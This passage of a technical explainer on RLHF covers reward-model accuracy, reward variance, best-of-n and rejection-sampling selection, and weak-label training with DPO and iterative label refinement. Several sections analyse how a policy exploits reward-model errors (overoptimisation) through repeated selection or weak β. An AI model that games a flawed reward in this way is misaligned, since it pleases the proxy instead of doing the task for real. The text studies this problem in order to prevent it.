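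| Skywork V2 8B | 84.1 | 79.6% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
| RM-Gemma 2B | 30.6 | 77.8% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

OffsetBias was the most accurate of the 13 reward models on the training prompts, but it never ranked above sixth for the quality of the policy it produced. RM-Gemma was the least accurate, yet it ranked second or third for three of the four language models. InternLM2 produced the best policy for OLMo, but when the smaller Llama model was trained with it, a GPT judge preferred the trained model's responses to the untrained version's less than 1% of the time.

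Shang and colleagues then tried to improve on accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the average for the policy's responses, since such responses should lose probability anyway. Estimating that average requires sampling a few responses per prompt (they used ten). Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. For the smaller Llama model, InternLM2 still scored higher on it than four reward models that had improved the policy. For Qwen, an untuned base model, it barely differed from plain accuracy, probably because the policy's responses were so poor that few rejected responses scored below their average.

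A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2's prompts predicted the quality of the trained policy much less well than its accuracy on the training prompts did. Skywork V2 had the highest benchmark score of the group, but it ranked tenth or lower by the quality of the policy it produced, whichever language model was trained on it.

Part of this disagreement may be about taste. When the researchers repeated the test on the smaller Llama model with Skywork V2 instead of ArmoRM as the true reward, the five reward models that produced the best policies were the other five Skywork models. None of those five had been in the top four for that model when ArmoRM was the true reward. The ranking of reward models depends heavily on which model serves as the true reward. Training on InternLM2 lowered the true reward by more than 1.7 points under either standard, so taste doesn't explain its failure.

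### Accurate but too flat

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still produce a poor policy. Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. At β = 0.5, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives the right answer 41% of the time, barely more than before training. Using the faulty reward model from the worked example, which ranks B first, raises that figure to 63% at the same β.

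In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) relate the speed of training to reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in that average therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

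They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to different mixes of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate but flat reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, and trained directly on ArmoRM. The true reward rose much more slowly with the flat reward model than with reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's responses correctly. During the first two passes over the prompts, training on one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and in some cases the true reward fell.

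After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only seven reward functions, one of which was built to be accurate but have low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

Random label noise also shrinks the gaps between scores. If flipped labels cut one gap from 0.85 to 0.49 and shrank all others in proportion, the variance of the scores would fall to a third of its original value. Developers can undo a uniform shrinkage by rescaling the scores, as both Razin and Shang did. But noise compresses strong preferences more than weak ones, and rescaling does not correct that. Rescaling also enlarges other effects on the score, such as the dependence on length that Wu found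 to grow with noise.

High reward variance therefore does not guarantee that a reward model will produce a good policy. In a second experiment by Razin and colleagues, RM-Gemma had the highest variance of four public reward models, and training on it produced the largest rise in its own score, but because of its errors it did not produce the largest rise in true reward. The best reward model also depended on which language model was being trained. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the starting policies are equally good, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the responses one policy tends to produce but similar scores to those another tends to produce.

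With best-of-n selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small its score gaps.

### Benchmarks checked against trained policies

Researchers had noticed the weak link between reward model accuracy and policy quality before these explanations appeared. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that language models trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones. For *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped at random. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. Accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still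 lead to quite different policies.

Calibration error, the gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy, barely predicted policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. So the better calibration that Shen and colleagues saw after flipping labels is not evidence that the reward model will train a better policy.

Newer benchmarks come with tests of how well their scores predict results in actual use. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and used each to pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard tasks. The benchmark scores and task results had a correlation of 0.87. They then trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but above a benchmark score of about 50, the policies were similarly good. The exceptions were reward models built on a different model lineage from the policy's, or fitted to different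 prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores and still failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

The similar results above 50 may be less reassuring than they look. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, so any later decline is not visible. A developer with only weak labels could not tell which checkpoint was best.

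Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked what kind of test pair would reveal such a decline. They worked with maths problems, where the correct answer is known. For each of 14 reward models, they selected the best of up to 1,024 responses and measured the area between the reward model's curve and the true one, which took over 500,000 generated responses per reward model. They then compared 16 cheaper test designs by how much of the variation in this area each could explain:

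| Correct response | Wrong responses | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| one, written by a person | one, from an untuned GPT-4 | 3% |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from an untuned GPT-4 | 18% |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | nine, from various models | 94% |

The original RewardBench uses the design in the top row for maths. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could distinguish them by length or style without checking the mathematics.

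The worked example shows why comparing A with many wrong answers helps. If we pair A with one wrong answer from the reference model, that answer is B only a sixth of the time, and the faulty reward model scores 83%. If A has to outscore nine wrong answers at once, at least one of them is B 81% of the time, and the reward model's score drops to 19%.

Kim, Kang and colleagues warn against choosing a reward model test only because it tracks overoptimisation. One test design explained close to 90% of the variation in their measure of overoptimisation but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained 83% of the variation in PPO results.

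Tests that match the task also predict policy quality better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that, across policies trained with 17 reward models, accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained over 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. For reward models that write out their reasoning, *R-Align* (2026) found that checking the reasoning as well as the verdict raised the correlation with policy quality to 0.95 on one dataset. The researchers who built each benchmark also chose the tasks it had to predict, so these figures probably overstate how well the benchmarks would predict results on other tasks.

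In at least one large test, a reward model's accuracy was a good predictor of how people judged the language model trained on it. Frick and colleagues had people vote on language models tuned with different reward models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that accuracy on human preference data predicted those votes better than any other measure they tried on the same data. However, the test labels and the votes both came from people on the same platform. A developer with weak labels has no such match between the test labels and the quality they want.

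### What to measure before training the policy

A developer can measure reward variance without labels by scoring several of the policy's responses to each training prompt. If the scores barely differ, training will be slow. Reading the highest- and lowest-scoring responses side by side may also show what the differences in score reflect, such as length.

A small number of trusted labels is most useful on the responses that the reward model scores highest. In the worked example, the highest-scoring of 16 responses is B 81% of the time, so checking 20 such responses with trusted labels would find about 16 wrong answers. Twenty random pairs of a right and a wrong answer would include only three or four with B. The responses should come from the policy that the developer intends to train, on the prompts that training will use, because results from other policies and prompts transfer poorly.

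It is also worth doing a short trial run and using trusted comparisons of the policy before and after. InternLM2's accuracy on the training prompts did not predict that it would ruin one Llama model and improve another, but a few dozen comparisons of the finished policies would have clearly shown the difference.

None of these checks shows how the reward model will score responses that the policy does not yet produce, which is where the robot-feeding reward model of Tien and colleagues failed. It is also unclear which measure works best when the labels contain systematic errors, because Wen, Lou and colleagues only flipped labels at random, and the experiments with ArmoRM used the same model to measure accuracy and to judge the policies.

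## What happens when a model is trained on outputs the reward model selects?

Developers can fine-tune the policy on the responses that the reward model scores highest, instead of using reinforcement learning. With the reward model from the worked example, keeping the best of 3 responses raises the share of right answers from 40% to 60%, but keeping the best of 16 lowers it to 19%.

### The procedure

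The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this method rejection sampling and describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented in the field. The steps are:

1. Choose a set of prompts, often the ones from an earlier round of fine-tuning, and fit a reward model.
2. Sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the current policy. Successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more.
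3. Score every response and keep the best one for each prompt, or every response above a threshold.
4. Fine-tune the policy on those responses, using the ordinary SFT loss.
5. Optionally, sample again from the new policy and repeat.

Some developers instead keep the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In the textbook's illustration, with five prompts and four responses to each, the top five responses include two for one prompt and none for another. Errors shared by every response to a prompt, which cancel when developers select within each prompt, affect this method. If the reward model scores all of a prompt's responses too high, that prompt takes up too much of the training data.

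The textbook also suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the policy on randomly chosen responses as a control. If the copy trained on the responses the reward model selected is no better than this one, the reward model's scores added nothing.

### The worked example under selection

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n selection returns a response $y$:

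$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the share that score strictly lower. The best of $n$ draws is $y$ when all score no higher than $y$ but not all score lower. In the worked example, only B (10% of responses) outscores the right answer, A, and only C (50%) scores below it. The share of right answers is therefore $0.9^n - 0.5^n$.

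| $n$ | A (right) | B (plausible) | C (plainly wrong) | Average score | KL from reference | $\log n - (n-1)/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 19% | 25% | 1.72 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 2.03 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 2.42 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 2.53 | 1.57 | 1.84 |

The first few extra draws mostly replace C with something better. Further draws mainly make it more likely that at least one is B, which the reward model then selects. Once $n$ reaches 9, selection gives the right answer less often than a single draw.

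Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so the shrinkage caused by random label noise is harmless if the order stays the same. An extremely high score has the same effect as any other top score, so a few extreme scores can't dominate the average as they can in reinforcement learning. But ranking a worse output above a better one does the same damage however close their scores are. Reinforcement learning, which also uses the size of the gaps between scores, reaches 67% right answers at its best setting, compared with 60% for best-of-n selection at its best.

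*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if ties are negligible, best-of-n selection gives the policy that is optimal under the KL-penalised objective when $\beta = 1/(n-1)$ and the score is $\log F(y)$. This score rewards avoiding bad responses much more than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 points, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.1. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes selection less likely to exploit reward-model errors. The worked example doesn't support this, since at a KL divergence of about 0.4, reinforcement learning gives 66% right answers and selection gives about 60%.

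### How far selection moves the policy

Researchers usually give the KL divergence of best-of-n selection as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. To derive this, suppose that every response is so rare that no two draws are ever the same or tie. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given one. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and for the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

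$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du \;=\; \log n + (n-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this figure, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the true divergence is lower by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. At $n = 16$, this guarantees that the formula is accurate to within 0.01 only if no response has a probability above about 1 in 48,000. Long answers will often meet that condition, but short ones won't. For a model that gives two answers equally often, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the worked example, the divergence can't exceed $\log 10$, or 2.30, which is its value when the policy always answers B.

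Either way, the policy moves slowly as $n$ grows. Selecting the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of at most 5.9. Wolf and colleagues' policies did worse than at the start of training once their divergence passed about 200. Best-of-n selection would need around $10^{87}$ responses to reach that divergence.

### One round and many rounds

The formula for $\pi_n$ also implies that selection can make a response at most $n$ times as likely, however high its score. If B made up 0.1% of the reference model's responses, best-of-16 selection could raise its share to at most 1.6%. A single round with a fixed $n$ therefore limits how far the policy can exploit any one error.

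The same limit applies to good responses. A right answer that appears once in a thousand draws rises to at most 1.6%, and one the model never produces stays at zero. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of training can make the policy at most as good as best-of-$n$ selection from the starting model. It describes an alternative in which developers keep selecting among $n$ responses when the model is in use, and train the policy to do well under that selection.

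*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) fine-tuned product recommendation models on selected responses. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts, and a program checked them. Only 1,940 prompts (32%) had at least one acceptable response, so the rest contributed nothing to training. Fine-tuning on the accepted responses did not improve the model on development data. An 8-billion-parameter model given the same treatment improved on development data, but its test score fell from 0.237 to 0.211.

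Repeating the procedure removes the limit. Sessa and colleagues note that taking the best of $n$ responses from a best-of-n policy is the same as taking the best of $n^2$ from the original policy. After $k$ rounds, the result is the same as taking the best of $n^k$. With best-of-3 selection in the worked example, the share of right answers is 60% after one round, 39% after two and 6% after three. If the highest-scoring response starts with a probability of 0.1%, three rounds of best-of-16 selection raise it to 1.6%, 23% and then 98%, whether the response is right or wrong.

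These figures assume that the policy learns each round's best-of-n distribution perfectly. Fine-tuning on selected responses penalises the policy heavily for missing responses that selection might return, but only lightly for producing other responses. In a summarisation experiment with $n = 8$, Sessa and colleagues found that this loss alone moved the policy towards high-ranking responses more slowly than a loss that also penalised those other responses. In practice, both the gains and the exploitation probably come more slowly than $n^k$ implies.

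Instead of keeping only the best response, we can keep every response that scores above a threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of 1 discards C and keeps A and B in their original proportions of four to one. The policy then learns to give the right answer 80% of the time, which is better than best-of-n selection achieves at any $n$. Repeating the round with the same threshold changes nothing, because every response now passes. But if the threshold rises each round to keep only the top half, the share of right answers falls from 80% to 60% and then to 20%. The fixed threshold works here because the labeller reliably recognises C and because A is more common than B to begin with.

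### What the variants keep and how often they resample

Selection began as a way to improve answers while a model was in use. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, also used the selected responses for training. For each new version, the developers sampled from the latest model and kept the best response to each prompt. At first they trained only on samples from the previous version, and the third version got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. They then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which they report fixed the problem, though they give no figures. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples, and the smaller models trained on its responses.

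*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples from the updated policy much more often. Each round generated 8 to 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts and fine-tuned the policy on the best response to each prompt. The rounds continued until the reward levelled off, which took 10 to 18 rounds. If the policy learned perfectly from each round, ten rounds of best-of-32 selection would amount to choosing the best of about $10^{15}$ responses.

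The RAFT paper tested its method on LLaMA-7B, using a reward model that was right on 75% of held-out pairs from HH-RLHF. The policy's average score rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for a policy trained with PPO. People preferred RAFT's response to that PPO policy's on 66 of 100 prompts and the PPO policy's on 14, with 20 ties. They also preferred RAFT to a PPO policy with a weaker KL penalty, by 44 to 32. A policy trained on the best of 32 responses beat one trained on the best of 8, by 40 to 24, so the extra selection had done no visible harm at 32 responses. The comparison with PPO is uneven because memory limits restricted PPO to training a small set of added parameters, while RAFT trained the whole model.

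ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples less often. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes a "Grow" step that generates a large dataset from the current policy and several "Improve" steps that reuse it. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified this into ReST-EM, which uses pass-or-fail rewards on maths and coding problems. According to *B-STaR* (2024), ReST-EM samples from the latest policy but restarts training from the original model each round. *Beyond Human Data* reports significant gains in first-attempt accuracy but warns that the policy may still fall short of what the model can reach with many attempts.

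Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, repeatedly trains the policy towards best-of-2 selection from a recent copy of itself.

| Method | What it keeps | When it samples again |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | best response per prompt, later also the best from earlier versions | for each new version of the model |
| RAFT | best of 8 to 32 responses per prompt | after every 2,048 prompts |
| ReST | responses with high enough rewards | after several rounds of training on the same samples |
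| ReST-EM | responses that pass a check | every round, with training restarted from the original model |
| BOND | no fixed set; it imitates best-of-2 selection | throughout training |

To reduce forgetting, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) runs a loop like RAFT's until the reward is stable, then fine-tunes the original model on the selected responses from every round. The original model doesn't go through every intermediate update, but it still learns from responses produced by many rounds of selection, including any that exploit the reward model.

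### How developers use the method now

Some large developers have continued to use learned reward models to select outputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of BOND among its training methods, along with weight-averaged reward models fitted to human feedback.

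Many recent projects instead keep responses that pass a check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the project kept only correct responses, added about 200,000 other examples, fine-tuned on the combined set, and then did more reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) also selected responses between two stages of reinforcement learning. It drew four responses per question, kept about a million examples, and trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them.

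*Marathoner* (2026) has another model, Kimi K3, carry out tasks as an agent, then fine-tunes a 9-billion-parameter model on the 40,820 attempts that passed every test. In *WHALE* (2026), the model trains only on its own accepted attempts and generates new attempts as training proceeds. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) combines the two selection rules by taking the best of several written explanations and keeping it only if it helps a model predict the right product.

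A pass-or-fail check works like a fixed threshold. Drawing more responses makes it more likely that at least one passes, but the check doesn't favour one passing response over another. The check still has to be correct, and many tasks that rely on weak labels have no such check.

The benefit also depends on how good the model already is. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested DPO with and without a rejection-sampling stage before it. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.0% before either stage, 42.8% after rejection sampling and DPO, and 37.1% after DPO alone. Selection made little difference for a 27-billion-parameter model, which started at 79.0% and scored 79.6% after both stages and 78.8% after DPO alone.

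### Theory for an imperfect reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much true reward best-of-n selection loses because of errors in the reward model. They compare it with some better policy $\pi^*$ on a single prompt. Besides $n$, their bound depends on the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's responses, $\varepsilon^2$, and on coverage, which measures how readily the reference model produces the responses that $\pi^*$ favours:

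$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A low $C$ means good coverage. If $\pi^*$ always gives A in the worked example, $C$ is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the reference model gave the right answer only once in a thousand draws, $C$ would be 1,000. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the loss of true reward is at most about

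$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

once $n$ is sufficiently larger than $C$. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, because more draws are likelier to include a good response. The second term grows because selection can make any response up to $n$ times as likely, so the average squared error on selected responses can be up to $n$ times as large.

For example, suppose the reward model scores every response correctly except a worthless one, which it scores highest. If the reference model produces that response 1% of the time, $\varepsilon^2$ is only 0.01. Best-of-n selection returns it 15% of the time at $n = 16$ and 63% of the time at $n = 100$.

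The best $n$ balances the two terms and gives a loss of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues also prove that any method that uses only samples, their probabilities and their scores must, in the worst case, lose at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and we ignore $C$ and the constants, best-of-n selection loses 0.01, while a method that matched this bound would lose 0.001. In general, no choice of $n$ closes this gap, but the right choice closes it up to a logarithmic factor if $\pi^*$ makes no response more likely than the reference model does by more than a modest factor. This is often true when answers are simply right or wrong.

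Their correction, which they call inference-time pessimism, gives each response the probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is. The program draws $n$ responses, uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$, and goes through the responses in turn, accepting each with a chance proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts. A response's weight grows in proportion to its score above the cut-off, so a slightly higher score brings only a limited advantage, and drawing more responses doesn't increase it.

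In the worked example, setting this $\beta$ to 0.5 puts the cut-off at 1.28 and gives the right answer 74% of the time, however large $n$ is. But setting it to 0.1 gives the right answer 48% of the time. The correction makes it safe to raise $n$, but the developer still has to choose $\beta$, and the best value depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n selection and their correction to it on Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 responses per question. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n selection lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while the correction raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With a better reward model, the two methods raised accuracy by 12.1% and 12.0%. These results support the claim that the correction prevents damage at large $n$. They don't show that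 it beats best-of-n selection with a well-chosen $n$, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for their own method but did not tune $n$.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, underrated best-of-n selection. Because reward models learn from comparisons, the newer paper measures their error by how often they misorder two responses from the reference model. It measures success by how often the selected response beats a new one from the reference model. By these measures, best-of-n selection with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though a large $n$ can still make results worse.

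As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing $n$ responses and returning a random one from the top $1/M$. With $M = 2$, this is the threshold rule that gave the right answer 80% of the time in the worked example, and raising $n$ does no harm. With $M = 10$, it returns B almost every time. They expect best-of-n selection to remain the standard method where developers don't need to raise $n$ freely.

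A developer with only weak labels would struggle to choose $n$, $\beta$ or $M$, because the right choice depends on how wrong the reward model is.

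## With weak labels, is it better to optimise the policy or to improve the training data?

Developers usually fine-tune a policy on demonstrations, which are example responses that people or another model wrote, before it learns from preferences. They can then use preference labels to train the policy further or to repair the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues found that repairing the demonstrations works better when both they and the labels are weak. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) got large gains from DPO on pairs of mediocre answers, but they started from a better model and had a more reliable way to tell which answer was better.

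### Weak demonstrations and weak comparisons

Ye and colleagues created weak data for half of each dataset, much as Burns and colleagues had. They trained one copy of a small model to write demonstrations and another to compare responses. They then trained a larger model on the weak demonstrations with SFT, followed by several rounds of DPO in which the small model chose between the larger model's own responses.

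The tasks were school maths problems, database queries in SQL, and following instructions while refusing unsafe requests. The weak models had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the policies had 7 or 70 billion. On every task, SFT made the policy better than the weak model that wrote its demonstrations, but left it much worse than the same policy trained on correct demonstrations. DPO then improved the policy little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

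The table shows accuracy on the maths problems for a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 2-billion-parameter labeller. IPO, cDPO and rDPO are variants of DPO meant to tolerate noisy labels. Iterative label refinement (ILR) is the researchers' own method for repairing demonstrations.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
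| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The variants may have failed because they assume that labels are flipped at random, while a small model's errors are systematic. These DPO runs already used only the 15% of comparisons that the labeller was most confident about. Training on all the comparisons gave 32% accuracy after one round, instead of 36%.

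### Repairing the demonstrations

Each round of ILR has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on. On prompts it has seen, a model is likely to repeat the mistakes in the demonstrations.
3. Ask the weak labeller to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lose. Ye and colleagues replaced at most 15% per round, starting with the labeller's most confident choices.
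5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model from scratch on the updated dataset.

The labeller doesn't need to be very good if the new answers are better on average. Suppose 30% of the demonstrations and 40% of the new answers are right, independently of each other. When only one of the two is right, the new answer is the right one 61% of the time. If the developer follows every verdict, the dataset improves as long as the labeller picks the right answer in more than 39% of these cases.

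When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without asking the labeller, performance fell on every task, although by the same arithmetic it should have improved. They suspect that models degrade when they train on their own unfiltered output, so the comparisons seem to have a benefit that the arithmetic leaves out.

ILR can still spread a systematic error, though slowly. In the worked example, suppose the demonstrations start with the reference model's mix of answers, each new model reproduces the current mix, the labeller judges every pair afresh, and the developer follows every verdict. The share of right answers rises from 40% to 55%, 67% and 71% over the first three rounds, then falls to 41% by the tenth.

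Repeated best-of-2 selection with the fitted reward model does worse, peaking at 59% and falling to 19% after four rounds. The fitted reward model loses the 40% of verdicts that favour the right answer, A, over the plausible wrong one, B, whereas using the individual labels directly keeps them.

### Why weak feedback and a weak starting model are a bad combination

DPO did improve the maths policy when the comparisons came from an answer key. Ye and colleagues then varied β. Smaller values worked better with correct comparisons but led to overoptimisation with weak ones, where only a suitably large β brought any improvement. But a policy that has learned mistakes from weak demonstrations needs to change a lot, which a large β prevents.

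The worked example shows the same dilemma if we start from a worse model, which gives A 5% of the time, B 10% and the plainly wrong answer, C, 85%. No value of β raises the share of right answers above 19% with the weak labels, but a β of 0.1 raises it above 99% with labels from a careful labeller who prefers A to B 70% of the time.

ILR avoids the dilemma by retraining from the pretrained model, so no penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. After one round, ILR's policies had moved further from the initial SFT model than DPO's had.

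Ye and colleagues did not test a separate reward model with PPO, and they list this as a limitation. The best policy for a given β has the same formula under either method, so the dilemma should also arise with PPO. Its size in practice is uncertain because the two methods train the policy differently.

A repeat of the comparison used hurried people and a 70-billion-parameter policy. Workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations in one to two minutes each, and others made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described an unmapped natural forest. After a later comparison, ILR replaced this with a model's correct explanation. ILR improved the policy faster than DPO. With a small β, DPO gained quickly and then levelled off. The workers' comparisons were fairly reliable, which probably explains why DPO helped at all.

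### Learning from the difference between two mediocre answers

Geng and colleagues worked with Tülu 3, an openly documented family of language models. Its developers had strong models answer 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had a small model write every preferred answer and an even smaller one from the same family write every rejected answer. No person or model compared the two answers. They used DPO on these pairs to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model that had only been through SFT.

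| Preference data | Preferred model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO | Tülu on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best of these small-model datasets matched the original data, using answers from a model about as good as the one being trained. By contrast, SFT on the preferred Llama answers lowered the Tülu model's maths score.

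The contrast is clearer in an earlier test, in which Geng and colleagues removed the better models' responses from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. The model's average score was 63.9 before this training. SFT on the preferred responses lowered it to 56.1, while DPO on the same preference pairs raised it to 64.5.

They also isolated the effect with a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per response before training.

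| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moves the model towards the examples, while DPO moves it in the direction of the difference between the rejected and preferred answers, well past the preferred one. The model trained with DPO to prefer 3 headings to 2 ended up making almost every word a heading. If the preferred answers also differ from the rejected ones in some unwanted way, DPO can exaggerate that difference too.

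### What the pairs teach

We can work out what score such pairs imply. If model $c$ writes every preferred answer and model $r$ every rejected one, then among pairs containing $y_1$ and $y_2$, the share in which $y_1$ is preferred is

$$\frac{c(y_1)\,r(y_2)}{c(y_1)\,r(y_2)+c(y_2)\,r(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{c(y_1)}{r(y_1)}-\log\frac{c(y_2)}{r(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of $\log(c/r)$. An answer scores highly if the larger model gives it proportionally more often than the smaller one does.

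Suppose the smaller model gives the right answer, A, 20% of the time, and the wrong answers B and C 10% and 70% of the time. If the larger model gives A, B and C 40%, 10% and 50% of the time, A becomes twice as common and gets the highest score. If it gives them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, B becomes three times as common and gets the highest score instead. In both cases, the preferred answer, which comes from the larger model, is right in 73% of the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Errors that both models make equally often cancel, but errors that the larger model makes more often do not.

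Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression. The student and both teachers are linear classifiers, each with a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse one. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's labels and lowers that of the worse teacher's, so only examples on which they disagree have any effect. On average, the student moves along the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's. A sufficient condition for a short enough run to help is

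$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \times (\text{overlap of the student's errors with the teachers' difference})$$

If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the left side is about 0.096. When the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's and $d$ is 2,000, the right side is typically about 0.013 in magnitude, so the condition nearly always holds. But if the better teacher shares the student's errors and the worse one doesn't, the right side is 0.385 and training harms the student.

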